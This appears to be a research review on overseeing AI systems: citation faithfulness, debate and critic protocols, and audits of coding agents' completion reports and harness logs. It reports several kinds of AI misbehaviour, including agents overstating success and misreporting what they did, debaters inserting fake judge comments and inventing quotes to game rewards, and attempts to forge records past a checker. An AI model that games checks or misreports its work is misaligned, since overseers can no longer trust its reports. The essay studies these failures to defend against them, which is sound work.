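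Removing a source can also make it look influential when only the answer's wording has changed. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, and removed each of the ten documents supplied with the question in turn. They based 80% of each document's influence score on changes in the answer's words and 20% on changes in its citations. They concluded that one of the two cited documents had only weak influence, while seven uncited ones affected the output.

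But the ten scores averaged 0.97, and no score can exceed 1, so even the lowest must have been at least about 0.65. Removing any document changed most of the output, so "weak" here only means weaker than the others. A better score would measure whether the nationality changed rather than the phrasing. The example also comes from a model with 3 billion parameters and covers only one question, because running the removals on all 7,405 test questions would have taken about 11 times as much computation.

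### Tracing the citation inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal calculations can look for the parts that produce a citation. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same question with either a relevant document or an irrelevant one. For example, they asked for the capital of Uganda and supplied the sentence "Kampala is the capital of Uganda". They then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to start a citation or to end the sentence.

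The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the same name, such as Uganda, appeared in both the document and the question. The model's internal representation of the answer, Kampala, was not among the parts that most affected that decision. This fits the planting results, because a model that cites by matching names could easily cite the wrong source.

Strengthening the parts involved in citing restored over 90% of missing citations, which is good evidence that those parts help cause citations. However, van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced the answer itself, so they can't say how often the model used the same document for the answer and the citation. They also studied only one model, mostly with one document at a time.

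### Comparing an agent's reasoning with its searches

A search agent leaves more to examine, because it writes down its reasoning between searches. *Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced VERITAS, a training method built on three checks: whether each search follows from the reasoning before it, whether the next piece of reasoning uses what the search found, and whether the final answer follows from the last piece of reasoning. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several facts, the search agent Search-R1 passed the first check 82% of the time, the second 56% and the third 77%.

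These checks show whether the written steps fit together, not what caused the answer. A version of Search-R1 with an extra reward for correct formatting passed the second check only 24% of the time on HotpotQA, yet its answers were just as accurate. It often went straight to the next search without discussing the results of the previous one. It may have used those results anyway, or it may not have used them at all.

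Rewarding the second check raised the average pass rate over seven sets of questions from 61% to 70%, and accuracy from 43.1% to 44.7%. When the researchers applied the reward from the start of training rather than phasing it in, the pass rate reached 77% but accuracy was only 43.3%. They interpret this as gaming of the reward. The extra consistency didn't produce better answers, though the accuracy gap is small.

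### How the layout of a source affects citations

When several sources support the same claim, a model must choose which to cite. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) tested what affects that choice. They saved complete search sessions by GPT-5.4 and found 113 pairs of documents that appeared to support the same fact. They then changed the order of each pair or rewrote one document, as prose or with headings and lists. After each change, they had the model write its answer again with everything else unchanged.

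The structured version received about half a citation more per answer than the prose version, on top of an average of 2.7. The total number of citations per answer did not clearly change. A reader who counts citations to judge which source mattered most may therefore be misled by the page's layout.

The order of search results affected citations less than the original sessions suggested. In those sessions, the model cited 85% of documents that first appeared at the top of the results and 43% of those that first appeared in fifth place. But moving a document above its rival raised its chance of being cited by only 8 percentage points in the main experiment and did not change it in a second set of pairs. Most of the original gap probably arose because search engines put better pages first.

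Running the same input again changed whether the model cited a given document 15% of the time. That is about as often as planted words moved the original Qwen model's citations to previously uncited passages on Natural Questions and HAGRID. Khan and Bhuyan avoided this variation by removing randomness from the model's choice of words. Anyone who runs a planting or editing test on a commercial system may mistake this noise for an effect unless they repeat both the altered and the unaltered versions.

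### Asking the model

Models' reports of what influenced their answers are unreliable. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tested whether models report that a suggestion in the prompt affected their answer. When it had, Claude Opus 5.5 reported this in 10% of cases, GPT-6.1-sol in 17% and GPT-5.5 in 55%. GPT-5.5 also reported an influence in 23% of cases where the suggestion had made no difference. These models are far newer than those in the planting and editing tests, so the problem has not disappeared with scale. Training can help, because small open models trained for this task did better than all the frontier models on questions about common misconceptions.

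### When source use matters

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, distinguish sources that confirm an output from sources that helped produce it. They apply the second category mainly to training data, but the distinction also works for retrieved documents. They argue that some jobs need both. For example, a lawyer needs sources that confirm a generated document follows local law, and may also need to know which earlier documents its concepts came from.

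An overseer checking a single claim, such as the bridge's opening date, usually only needs to confirm it. Whether the model used the source it cites matters more when the overseer wants to predict the model's future answers.

Suppose a hospital's model recommends 10 mg of a drug and cites the current guideline. The hospital checks 59 such answers, finds that the guideline supports them all, and stops checking. If the guideline then changes to 5 mg, a model that answers from memory 10% of the time will still recommend 10 mg in about a tenth of cases. The earlier checks could not have revealed this, because the dose in the model's memory matched the guideline. Checking every new answer against the guideline would catch the errors. If the hospital can't do that, it should change the dose in a test copy of the guideline before it stops checking, and see whether the model's answers change to match.

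The hospital shouldn't want the model to follow every edit, though. If a typing error turns 10 mg into 1,000 mg, the best response is to point out the conflict, as Qwen2.5-14B sometimes did with dates. A reward for always repeating the source would discourage the model from reporting the conflict.

Whether a model used its source also matters when someone needs to know the reason for a decision. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), an audit of legal reasoning by models, describes verdicts that name a real and accurate authority but do not depend on it. Suppose a model rejects a benefit claim and cites a rule about income, but would have approved the same claim from an applicant of another nationality. The rule may fully support the rejection, so checking the citation would reveal nothing wrong. To find the real reason, an overseer would have to change only the nationality and run the case again.

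## Having a second model contest the evidence

Even a model that did use its source can mislead people by choosing what to quote from it. Here is an invented story:

"Everyone in the village knew that Tomas had emptied the cash box. He had left on the morning boat without a word to his sister. At dusk, Ines lifted the loose board by the stove and counted the money she had taken from the box."

Suppose someone who hasn't read a story asks a model who took the money. The model answers "Tomas" and quotes the story's first sentence. The quote is exact and supports the claim when read alone, so it passes both a string match and a support check. But the story's last sentence shows that Ines was the thief, which no check of the first quote alone can reveal. GopherCite's reward model had the same limitation, and the WebGPT paper warns that training could favor convincing but one-sided sources.

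One remedy is a debate, in which two models that have read the text argue for opposing answers before a judge who hasn't. The judge may be a person or a weaker model, and each debater scores only if the judge picks its answer. A program searches the text for each quote and marks it as verified or unverified. The model arguing for Ines can now improve its chance of scoring by quoting the last sentence, and the judge can weigh two verified quotes that favor different answers. The village may have been wrong about Tomas, but it's hard to find an innocent reading of the sentence about Ines.

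Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question that model. In most experiments, they assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

### Early experiments with hidden stories

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. They debated questions about science fiction stories that the judge could not read. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of verified quotes, and the judge decided when to end the debate. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a similar setup with AI debaters.

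| Study | Debaters | Judges | Accuracy with consultancy | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | AI models | 54% | 76% |

Human consultants quoted slightly more of the story per round than human debaters did, yet their judges made more mistakes. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. A debate opponent can supply that evidence, but in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had left out important evidence. GPT-4 was bad at finding evidence. It quoted less than half as much as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotes.

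Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotes contributed by having the models present only quotes, only arguments, or both. AI judges were most accurate with quotes alone and least accurate with arguments alone, because free text made it easier to defend the wrong answer. Some judges also accepted unverified quotes despite instructions not to, so deleting those quotes would be safer than labeling them. Khan and colleagues warn that their results apply only where debaters can provide verified evidence, because otherwise the dishonest side could invent a different story.

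*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy throughout. But when the questions came with an article, AI judges did better reading it themselves than judging a debate about it. When the debaters had no hidden article to draw on, judges weaker than the debaters did little or no better with debate than when answering alone. Much of debate's early success therefore came from showing the judge hidden evidence, so an overseer who has time to read the source should do so.

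Consultancy is also an easy baseline to beat when half the consultants have to defend a wrong answer. In a more realistic version, the model chose which answer to defend. When an opponent challenged the model, judges were much better at catching its wrong choices, but they also rejected more of its correct ones.

### Newer experiments

The largest recent test with people found a smaller benefit. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people across five experiments to judge claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half began with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the claims without a hidden text.

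Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it at about 50%. The debate percentages work out to 38 of 92 judges being right before the debate and 53 after. This is good evidence that debate changed some mistaken judges' minds, but 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than chance. The consultancy group also started 10 points higher, and the 9-point difference between the groups' final scores could easily be due to chance. Combining several judges' answers by weighted voting did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

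AI judges had mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. A strong model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model that could see the whole problem judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairings of models, the judge did better with the critic than when the solver defended its answer unopposed. Scores that gave equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers rose by 7 to 16 points in those pairings, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions.

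In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also tended to summarize the critic's objections instead of checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can measure both conditions before relying on a critic.

A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. This suggests a simple design for citations, though none of these experiments tested it. A second model would search the source for the passage that most strongly contradicts each claim, a program would verify the quote, and the overseer would see it next to the quote supporting the claim. At the illustrative 30 seconds per quote used earlier, checking 40 claims would take 40 minutes instead of 20, compared with 2 hours 40 minutes using links to whole pages.

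### Training with a critic

Developers mainly want to use debate to produce rewards for training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's eight votes that accepted its answer. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic, whose reward was the share of votes that rejected the solver's answer.

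| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Rewards based on the true answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows. More usefully, accuracy held up as training continued. Without the critic, accuracy declined while the reward kept rising, so a developer who lacked the true answers would not know when to stop training. The solver had learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge or a critic, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every solution.

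The critic also learned to manipulate the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions, but training rewarded only rejections, which overrode the instructions.

When the judge was weakened by removing its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, the critic routinely invented quotes from the solution it was criticizing. A string match would catch these fake quotes with almost no computation. Letting the solver reply also helped, even though both sides resorted to bold type and capital letters.

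The researchers contrast their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, which shows that adding a critic doesn't by itself prevent the reward from being exploited. In that work, the solver became more accurate, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections.

### When neither side can find the flaw

A debate can narrow a disagreement so that the judge doesn't have to read a long argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute over a large code change. The critic says one function returns the wrong value. The two sides trace the disagreement to a library call, and then to which version of the library the live system runs. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

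Barnes and Christiano tested this kind of debate in *Debate update* with human debaters, many of them arguing about physics problems. Early on, one side could give a false impression using only true claims, as in selective quotation. The rules required debaters to dispute a single claim, so the honest side had no false claim to dispute. They fixed this by also letting debaters dispute whether the claims, taken together, supported the answer.

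They had no fix for a second difficulty, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can build an argument so long that both sides know it contains a flaw but neither can find it.

For example, suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal the factors, which are impractical to find. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges, and says that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of those ten statements is false, but the honest debater would have to find the factor to know which one. If the honest debater guesses a range, the dishonest one can divide it into ten smaller ranges and repeat the trick.

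Random checks don't help much, because a judge would have to check 950 of 1,000 steps to have a 95% chance of finding the one that is wrong. The judge also can't just believe a debater who says there must be a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that the prime number example would fool a real judge, because searching for factors looks different from an ordinary proof. But they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and found no way to tell those arguments from honest ones. They concluded that an argument deserves trust only if it is short enough to search for a single flaw or would still hold with a few flaws in it.

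### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a debate in which the second model doesn't have to find the flaw. It only has to give reasonable probabilities:

1. The prover gives an answer and breaks the argument for it into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
3. The prover picks one subclaim, says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks that subclaim down in turn.
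4. After a set number of rounds, a person judges the small claim that remains.

The prover gains in proportion to the size of the estimator's error when it correctly predicts the error's direction, and loses when it gets the direction wrong. In most rounds, the error is measured by comparing the estimator's probability for a claim with its probabilities for the claim's parts. In the last round, the error is measured using the person's judgment. The prover also gets a small reward for agreeing with the estimator's initial view of the answer.

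In the prime number example, the estimator can assign each range a 90% chance of containing no factor, but no chance that all ten are empty. Suppose the prover picks a range at random and challenges the 90% as too low. If someone could check that range, the prover would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. Because the prover can't find the flaw either, it no longer gains an advantage by hiding it.

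The guarantee that an honest prover can win depends on the prover being able to answer every subclaim correctly and on the argument being stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε.

Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, which gives ρ = 4. If each study had a 5% chance of being wrong, the claim would have at most a 20% chance of being wrong. A conclusion that requires all ten of its subclaims to be true has ρ = 10, so the same 5% chance of error in each subclaim could give the conclusion up to a 50% chance of being wrong.

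The estimator's protection against a dishonest prover doesn't require stability. If the only available argument for a true answer is unstable, the protocol fails by rejecting that answer instead of accepting a false one.

The theorem is about idealized players and could be difficult to use in training. The estimator's computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each step, so that number must stay small. The guaranteed average payoff for an honest prover is also small, at 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the argument. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1/4,096, whereas the payoff from the final round alone can be as high as 1. Ordinary training noise could hide such a weak signal.

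### When a weak checker can rely on the answers

Most people have only one model to question, so their position is closer to consultancy. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out when questioning a model justifies accepting its claim. They build on interactive proofs, a branch of computer science in which a weak verifier tests the claims of a powerful but untrusted prover.

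In one example, a model claims that its conference schedule has no conflicts. Before questioning the model, the organizer lists every requirement, such as a speaker's two sessions not overlapping. The organizer then draws requirements at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. Only a passed check counts as evidence, however eloquent the model is.

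The guarantee has four conditions:

- A false claim must have a known minimum chance of failing each check, whatever the model says.
- The person's own rate of checking errors must have a known limit.
- The person must decide in advance how much evidence is enough.
- The number of rounds must have a limit, and reaching it without enough evidence means rejection.

Let h be the chance that a correctly performed check exposes a false claim, and c the chance that the person performs it correctly. If both stay the same in every round, a false claim passes n checks with a probability of at most

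(1 − ch)ⁿ.

One failed check ends the review, so a true claim must pass every check to be accepted. If the model always answers adequately, the probability of this is at least cⁿ. The table shows how many checks keep the chance of accepting a false claim below 5%.

| Chance that a check exposes a false claim | Person checks correctly | Checks needed | Minimum chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|---|
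| 1 in 20 | 100% | 59 | 100% |
| 1 in 20 | 99% | 60 | 55% |
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 5 | 95% |

With weak checks, even a 1% error rate could lead the organizer to reject almost half of all true claims. If the schedule has only 20 requirements, it's easier to check all 20 than to draw 60 at random. The method saves work when each check has a good chance of exposing a false claim, as in some randomized tests in mathematics.

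The organizer can still follow up on suspicious answers. These follow-up questions don't count as evidence by themselves, but the guarantee holds if each round that counts has a fixed chance of using a random check instead.

Zhang and colleagues have not tested the method with people. In simulations where a second model asked the questions, answers that went unrevised were more accurate for some pairs of models but not for others.

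Selective quotation doesn't meet the first condition well. If only one sentence in a long story contradicts the quote, a random draw will almost always miss it, and the reader would do better to read the whole story. A debate opponent can search for that sentence. But if the opponent finds nothing, the judge learns little without knowing how often it misses contradictions. Developers could measure this by giving it sources with known contradictions, much as experimenters plant errors to test human reviewers.

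## Evidence in agents' reports of their own work

A quote from the story can settle who emptied the cash box, but a coding agent's report that "all tests pass" is about something that happened on a computer. Its pointer has to lead to a record of that event, usually a tool trace, which lists the commands the agent ran and their output. Few people read the whole trace. Developers often decide whether to accept the work from the agent's final report, and the next agent to pick up the task may also rely on that report.

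### What a completion claim should name

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, propose that a claim of completion name four things:

- the version of the code or other product it concerns
- the conditions under which the agent checked it
- the record that supports it
- what remains unverified

In an invented example, an agent reports, "Fixed the double-charging bug. All tests pass and the fix is live." In the proposed form, the report might read:

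> Commit 4f2c9a1 stops the payment form from charging a card twice after a double click. All 38 payment tests passed on that commit with a simulated bank (full log in run 212). I have not run the other 412 tests or tried the form with the bank's own test system. The live site still runs the previous commit.

Filling in the details shows that two of the three original claims were wrong. The agent had run 38 of 450 tests, and the fix was not live. A reviewer can now open one log and decide whether 38 tests are enough. The reviewer can also use the commit ID to check whether the code has changed since the tests ran.

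The log has to be complete. In one case that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent ran a program that looks for errors in code, but kept only the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." It then reported "All clean". A later check found a formatting error and showed that the same line can appear even when the program has found problems.

The log also has to come from software rather than from the model's text. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, earlier models frequently made up tool calls and results as if a command had run. An interface can prevent this by fetching the log itself, much as deterministic quoting has software copy a source's words.

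Nobody has yet tested whether reports in this form change what developers accept. They take longer to read than "all tests pass", so they are most useful for claims that determine whether someone merges, deploys or builds on the work.

### How often reports go beyond the records

Yang and colleagues took one report from each of 435 randomly chosen sessions in SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents working on public code. They compared each report's claims with the records of the work. Of the reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that the records contradicted or did not support. The term does not imply intent to deceive.

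Of those 162 reports, 100 contained more than one unfaithful claim, so a reviewer who finds one should keep looking. The true share could be higher because the count excluded claims whose evidence was missing. The share may also differ inside companies, because the developers in SWE-chat volunteered to share their logs.

The researchers classified a separate set of 339 claims to find out what goes wrong. A user had challenged each claim, and the agent had then admitted that it was inaccurate or unsupported.

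| Category | Share of disputed claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent raised a search limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to expect all the results, but the page still requested 100 |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported that pending tasks had risen from 6 to 14, when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for a silent recording, although nothing had ruled out the others |
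| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported a new fix as "deployed and healthy", but the health check concerned an older version |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims fit two categories. They cover only errors that users noticed. Users easily notice when a promised feature doesn't work, but they may never return to a wrong explanation, so overstated success could be a smaller share of all unfaithful claims than of the errors users noticed.

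### Real work, cited for too much

The agents in these cases had often done real work. One merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a shared repository and reported "Done". The user had wanted the changes added to an existing pull request (a proposal to change a project's code). Every step in the trace was genuine, but the changes had not reached the pull request, because it tracked a contributor's separate copy of the repository and the agent had pushed to the main one.

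Another agent tested whether a plugin would start. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, but it used a simulated client instead of the real application. The agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but the plugin hung on the next attempt. Yang and colleagues suggest reporting the simulated test and its result, then saying that nobody has checked startup in the real application.

The test results were real but supported only part of what the agents claimed. In 110 of the disputed claims, the agent said something was complete when a part was missing. In another 71, it said the code would behave a certain way under a condition the code did not handle, and in 56 it treated an intermediate result as proof of the final one.

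### What a false report costs the user

After a user challenged a claim, dealing with it took an average of 4.3 more user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded model and tool time. A few long cases raised these averages, and the medians were 3 messages and 5.6 minutes. The slowest tenth of cases took over 32 minutes of recorded time.

These figures leave out the time users spent reading, thinking and testing between messages. They also include repairs that the work would have needed even if the agent had reported it accurately. After the misdirected push, for instance, the agent still had to send the changes to the right repository. The 12.7 minutes therefore include more than the time lost to the false statement.

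Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.3% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.9% in other sessions. The figure was still 30.7% without the messages that first raised the problem. Some of this dissatisfaction was probably with the broken software rather than the report. The study can't measure the harm from false claims that nobody challenged, which may be greater if another agent builds on them.

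### Checking a report against its trace

Yang and colleagues built an automatic checker called FaithDetector. It gives GPT-6 Astra the report and the trace of the work that preceded it, and tells the model to compare each claim with the trace and look for the four kinds of error. The baseline gave the same model the same material but asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

The main score is macro-F1. For unfaithful claims, F1 combines the share of a checker's alarms that are right with the share of unfaithful claims it catches, by the same formula as DR Tulu's score for each claim. Macro-F1 averages this with the equivalent score for faithful claims. FaithDetector scored (88.91 + 97.21) / 2 = 93.06%, and the baseline scored 80.42%, about 13 points lower. Both were good at recognizing faithful claims, which make up most of the total, so the average understates the difference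 in the errors they caught. The published rates imply these counts:

| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, out of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |

A reviewer who read only the claims that FaithDetector flagged would check 463 of 2,356, or about a fifth, and find 87% of the unfaithful ones. About 3% of the unflagged claims would be unfaithful, which a random audit could detect.

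The result may somewhat overstate FaithDetector's performance, because the same researchers designed the detector and labeled the claims, and they may have made the same mistakes in both. They also did not test whether the categories or the claim-by-claim procedure accounted for the result. Some false alarms occurred because FaithDetector was too strict. In one, the agent reported that an installation command had created a file. The command normally does this, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had confirmed that the file existed.

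A developer could use such a checker as a reward, but agents might then learn to evade it. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model that predicted what tools would return learned to add assurances of success. The judge gave it higher scores even though its predictions were no more accurate.

A reward for avoiding false claims could also teach agents to report as little as possible, much as the penalty for copying led models to refuse questions. The researchers propose a test, which they have not yet run, that scores three reports on the same work: one overstated, one accurate and one too cautious. The score for the work should be the same for all three, and the score for reporting should be highest for the accurate one.

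### When the work itself is poor

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined completion claims on a harder kind of task. The researchers gave coding agents 25 assignments to build, extend or improve another AI agent. They showed these builders a few example cases, then tested the finished agents on cases the builders had not seen. The best builders averaged only 19.1 out of 100 on building agents from scratch and 31.6 on extending existing ones.

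About one in seven final reports (6 of 42 on new agents and 3 of 19 on improved agents) claimed that work was complete when the builder's own records contradicted this. The rate is lower than Yang and colleagues' 37% partly because they counted any unsupported claim about the work, not just contradicted claims of completion.

The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed success, and none of the reports that admitted partial failure. Nine reports are too few to establish a rule, but reviewers with little time could reasonably start with the reports that claim complete success.

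The agents that the builders delivered had the same problem. Of the 33 extended agents, 13 reported outcomes that their own logs or stored data contradicted. One left four of its five required output categories empty in every test and still reported that its run was complete.

An accurate report could also have misled the customer. In eleven runs that built new agents, the agents scored at least 90 at the end of development but averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases. A builder could truthfully have reported the development score. If it had also described the test conditions, the customer would have known that the score came from just two example cases, which covered a small part of the request.

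### Are newer models more accurate about their work?

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes them as less likely than previous models to claim falsely that they had completed tasks. Digital Applied (2026) quotes Anthropic's June system card as finding that the earlier Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of coding work in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6.

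That is a very large improvement, but 4.6% on a developer's own test does not predict how often reports will be wrong in ordinary use. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) describes another part of the June card, in which Anthropic drew on 886 real sessions of its own staff using Mythos 5 and found six recurring patterns of failure. For example, the model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. The September card also describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often follows instructions to assert something false when it judges the harm to be low.

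### Who wrote the record

The checks in the SWE-chat and AgentSWE studies compare a report with a trace, so they depend on the trace being true. The trace usually comes from the harness, the software that runs the agent's tool calls. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked in *Hearsay* whether someone who was not present could check what the harness wrote.

A language model audited sixteen agent frameworks, citing the code behind each verdict, and found none that kept a record an outsider could verify without trusting the framework itself. Three kept only a log that their own software wrote, and the other thirteen kept nothing comparable. A model from another company agreed on fifteen frameworks and gave the sixteenth partial credit, but no person rechecked these verdicts.

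Records can mislead even when no one has altered them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, 19 of 28 records in one set of runs lacked calls that the model had made, with no sign that anything was missing. Across all five harnesses tested, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those 33 came from SWE-agent.

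A harness can seal its record with a hash chain, in which each entry carries a code calculated from its contents and from the entry before it. Changing an entry later breaks the chain, but the harness calculates the codes from whatever it wrote, true or not. When Dai and colleagues made a harness write false records in 28 runs, the seal still verified in all 28.

### What readers can tell from one record

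The researchers then gave 140 records to three language models, which had to name the fault in the code, quote their evidence and decide whether anyone had altered the record. The models also labeled whether each quote was corroborated, meaning that it came from something other than the agent's own words. Groups of people did some of the same tasks on samples.

| Reader | Named the fault | Called its evidence corroborated | Evidence that was corroborated | Altered records noticed | Unaltered records suspected |
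|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 87% | 69% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 96% | 41% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 94% | 48% | 49% | 20% |
| People, by majority | 11 of 14 tasks | – | – | 37% | 10% |

The models were good at finding the fault but overestimated their corroboration by 18 to 55 percentage points. Even the lower figures their estimates were compared with overstate corroboration, because they count tool output that the harness itself saved. Only 16% to 22% of the quotes came from material written outside the harness, which was a failing test from before the run and the code changes at the end. Readers could use these to confirm the fault and the final result, but they had to rely on the harness's own records for what happened in between.

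Gemini flagged the most altered records, largely because it flagged so many records overall. If 10 of 1,000 records were altered, then at these rates Gemini would correctly flag 8 or 9 and wrongly flag about 416, while Claude would correctly flag about 5 and wrongly flag about 50.

### Keeping a second record

Dai and colleagues tested a remedy that does not depend on a reader's judgment. They ran the agents in a sandbox that kept its own ledger of messages between the harness and the model, processes started, and files changed. The harness could not write to this ledger. A program then compared the ledger with the harness's own record to identify events missing from the record and entries that had no independent confirmation.

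In the strictest test, the researchers fixed the rules for comparison before making 84 new runs with another company's model. The program detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 records that nobody had altered. In 15 of those 84, it correctly reported missing tool calls that SWE-agent had dropped. In later runs with two more harnesses, it detected 52 of 56 alterations and again raised no false alarms on 56 unaltered records.

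The combined results are 116 of 122 alterations caught and no false alarms on 140 records. By the sampling formula used earlier, 140 records without a false alarm are still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 2%. At that rate, a search through 1,000 records, 10 of them altered, would find 9 or 10 of the altered records and wrongly flag up to about 21 others. If alterations are rare, most alarms could therefore still be false, although there would be far fewer of them than with any of the three models.

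In an earlier test, which shows what to expect with an unfamiliar harness, the program detected 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. The researchers then exempted material that legitimately appears in only one account, which reduced the false alarms to 1. They wrote some of these exemptions after seeing the records, so the later tests with fixed rules are better evidence.

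The program is also less reliable against someone who knows its rules. A model that could see the rules tried 100 times to add something false, and the original check missed 35 of those attempts. A revised check stopped all 50 attempts in a second round, but wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

Letting the models read the ledger did not help them name the fault, and Claude's success rate fell by six points in one set of runs. A developer who keeps a second record should have a program compare it with the first instead of asking reviewers to read it too.

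### What it costs and what it still can't show

In addition to the storage for the records it checks, the ledger needs at least 1.08 times as much again. The researchers' version took 2.78 times as much because two harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the sandbox kept every copy.

The program is only about 230 lines long, plus 15 to 26 for each record format. It is harder to route all traffic between the harness and the model through the sandbox, with no way around it. The team also has to protect the ledger, because it holds a second copy of everything the agent sent to the model, including any private code or customer data.

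If the last command's output never goes back to the model, the ledger contains only the command's exit code, a number that normally shows whether the command succeeded. But the exit code revealed the failure in all 11 runs where the harness reported a failed test as a pass to both the model and the record, and it raised no false alarms in 14 other runs.

The operator of the sandbox could rewrite the ledger. The model's provider keeps its own copies of the calls, and all 708 that the researchers retrieved matched the ledger exactly. Without such copies, an outsider has to trust the operator instead of the harness. The tests covered only five harnesses and runs of at most seven minutes, while many real agents work for hours.

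A second record would not have exposed the agent that pushed its changes to the wrong repository. It would have confirmed the merge, the 225 passing tests and the push, but the agent's report of "Done" would still have been wrong. Such a record can show that an event happened, but overstated success, the largest category of disputed claims, is usually about what the event proves.

A reviewer can often check a claim about tests against a simpler independent record. Many projects have a continuous-integration (CI) server, which runs the tests on a separate machine whenever someone changes the code. If the agent names the commit, the reviewer can look up the server's result without trusting the agent or its harness. In one SWE-chat conversation, an agent reported that it had pushed a fix for a failing Windows build, and the user replied that it was "still failing in CI".
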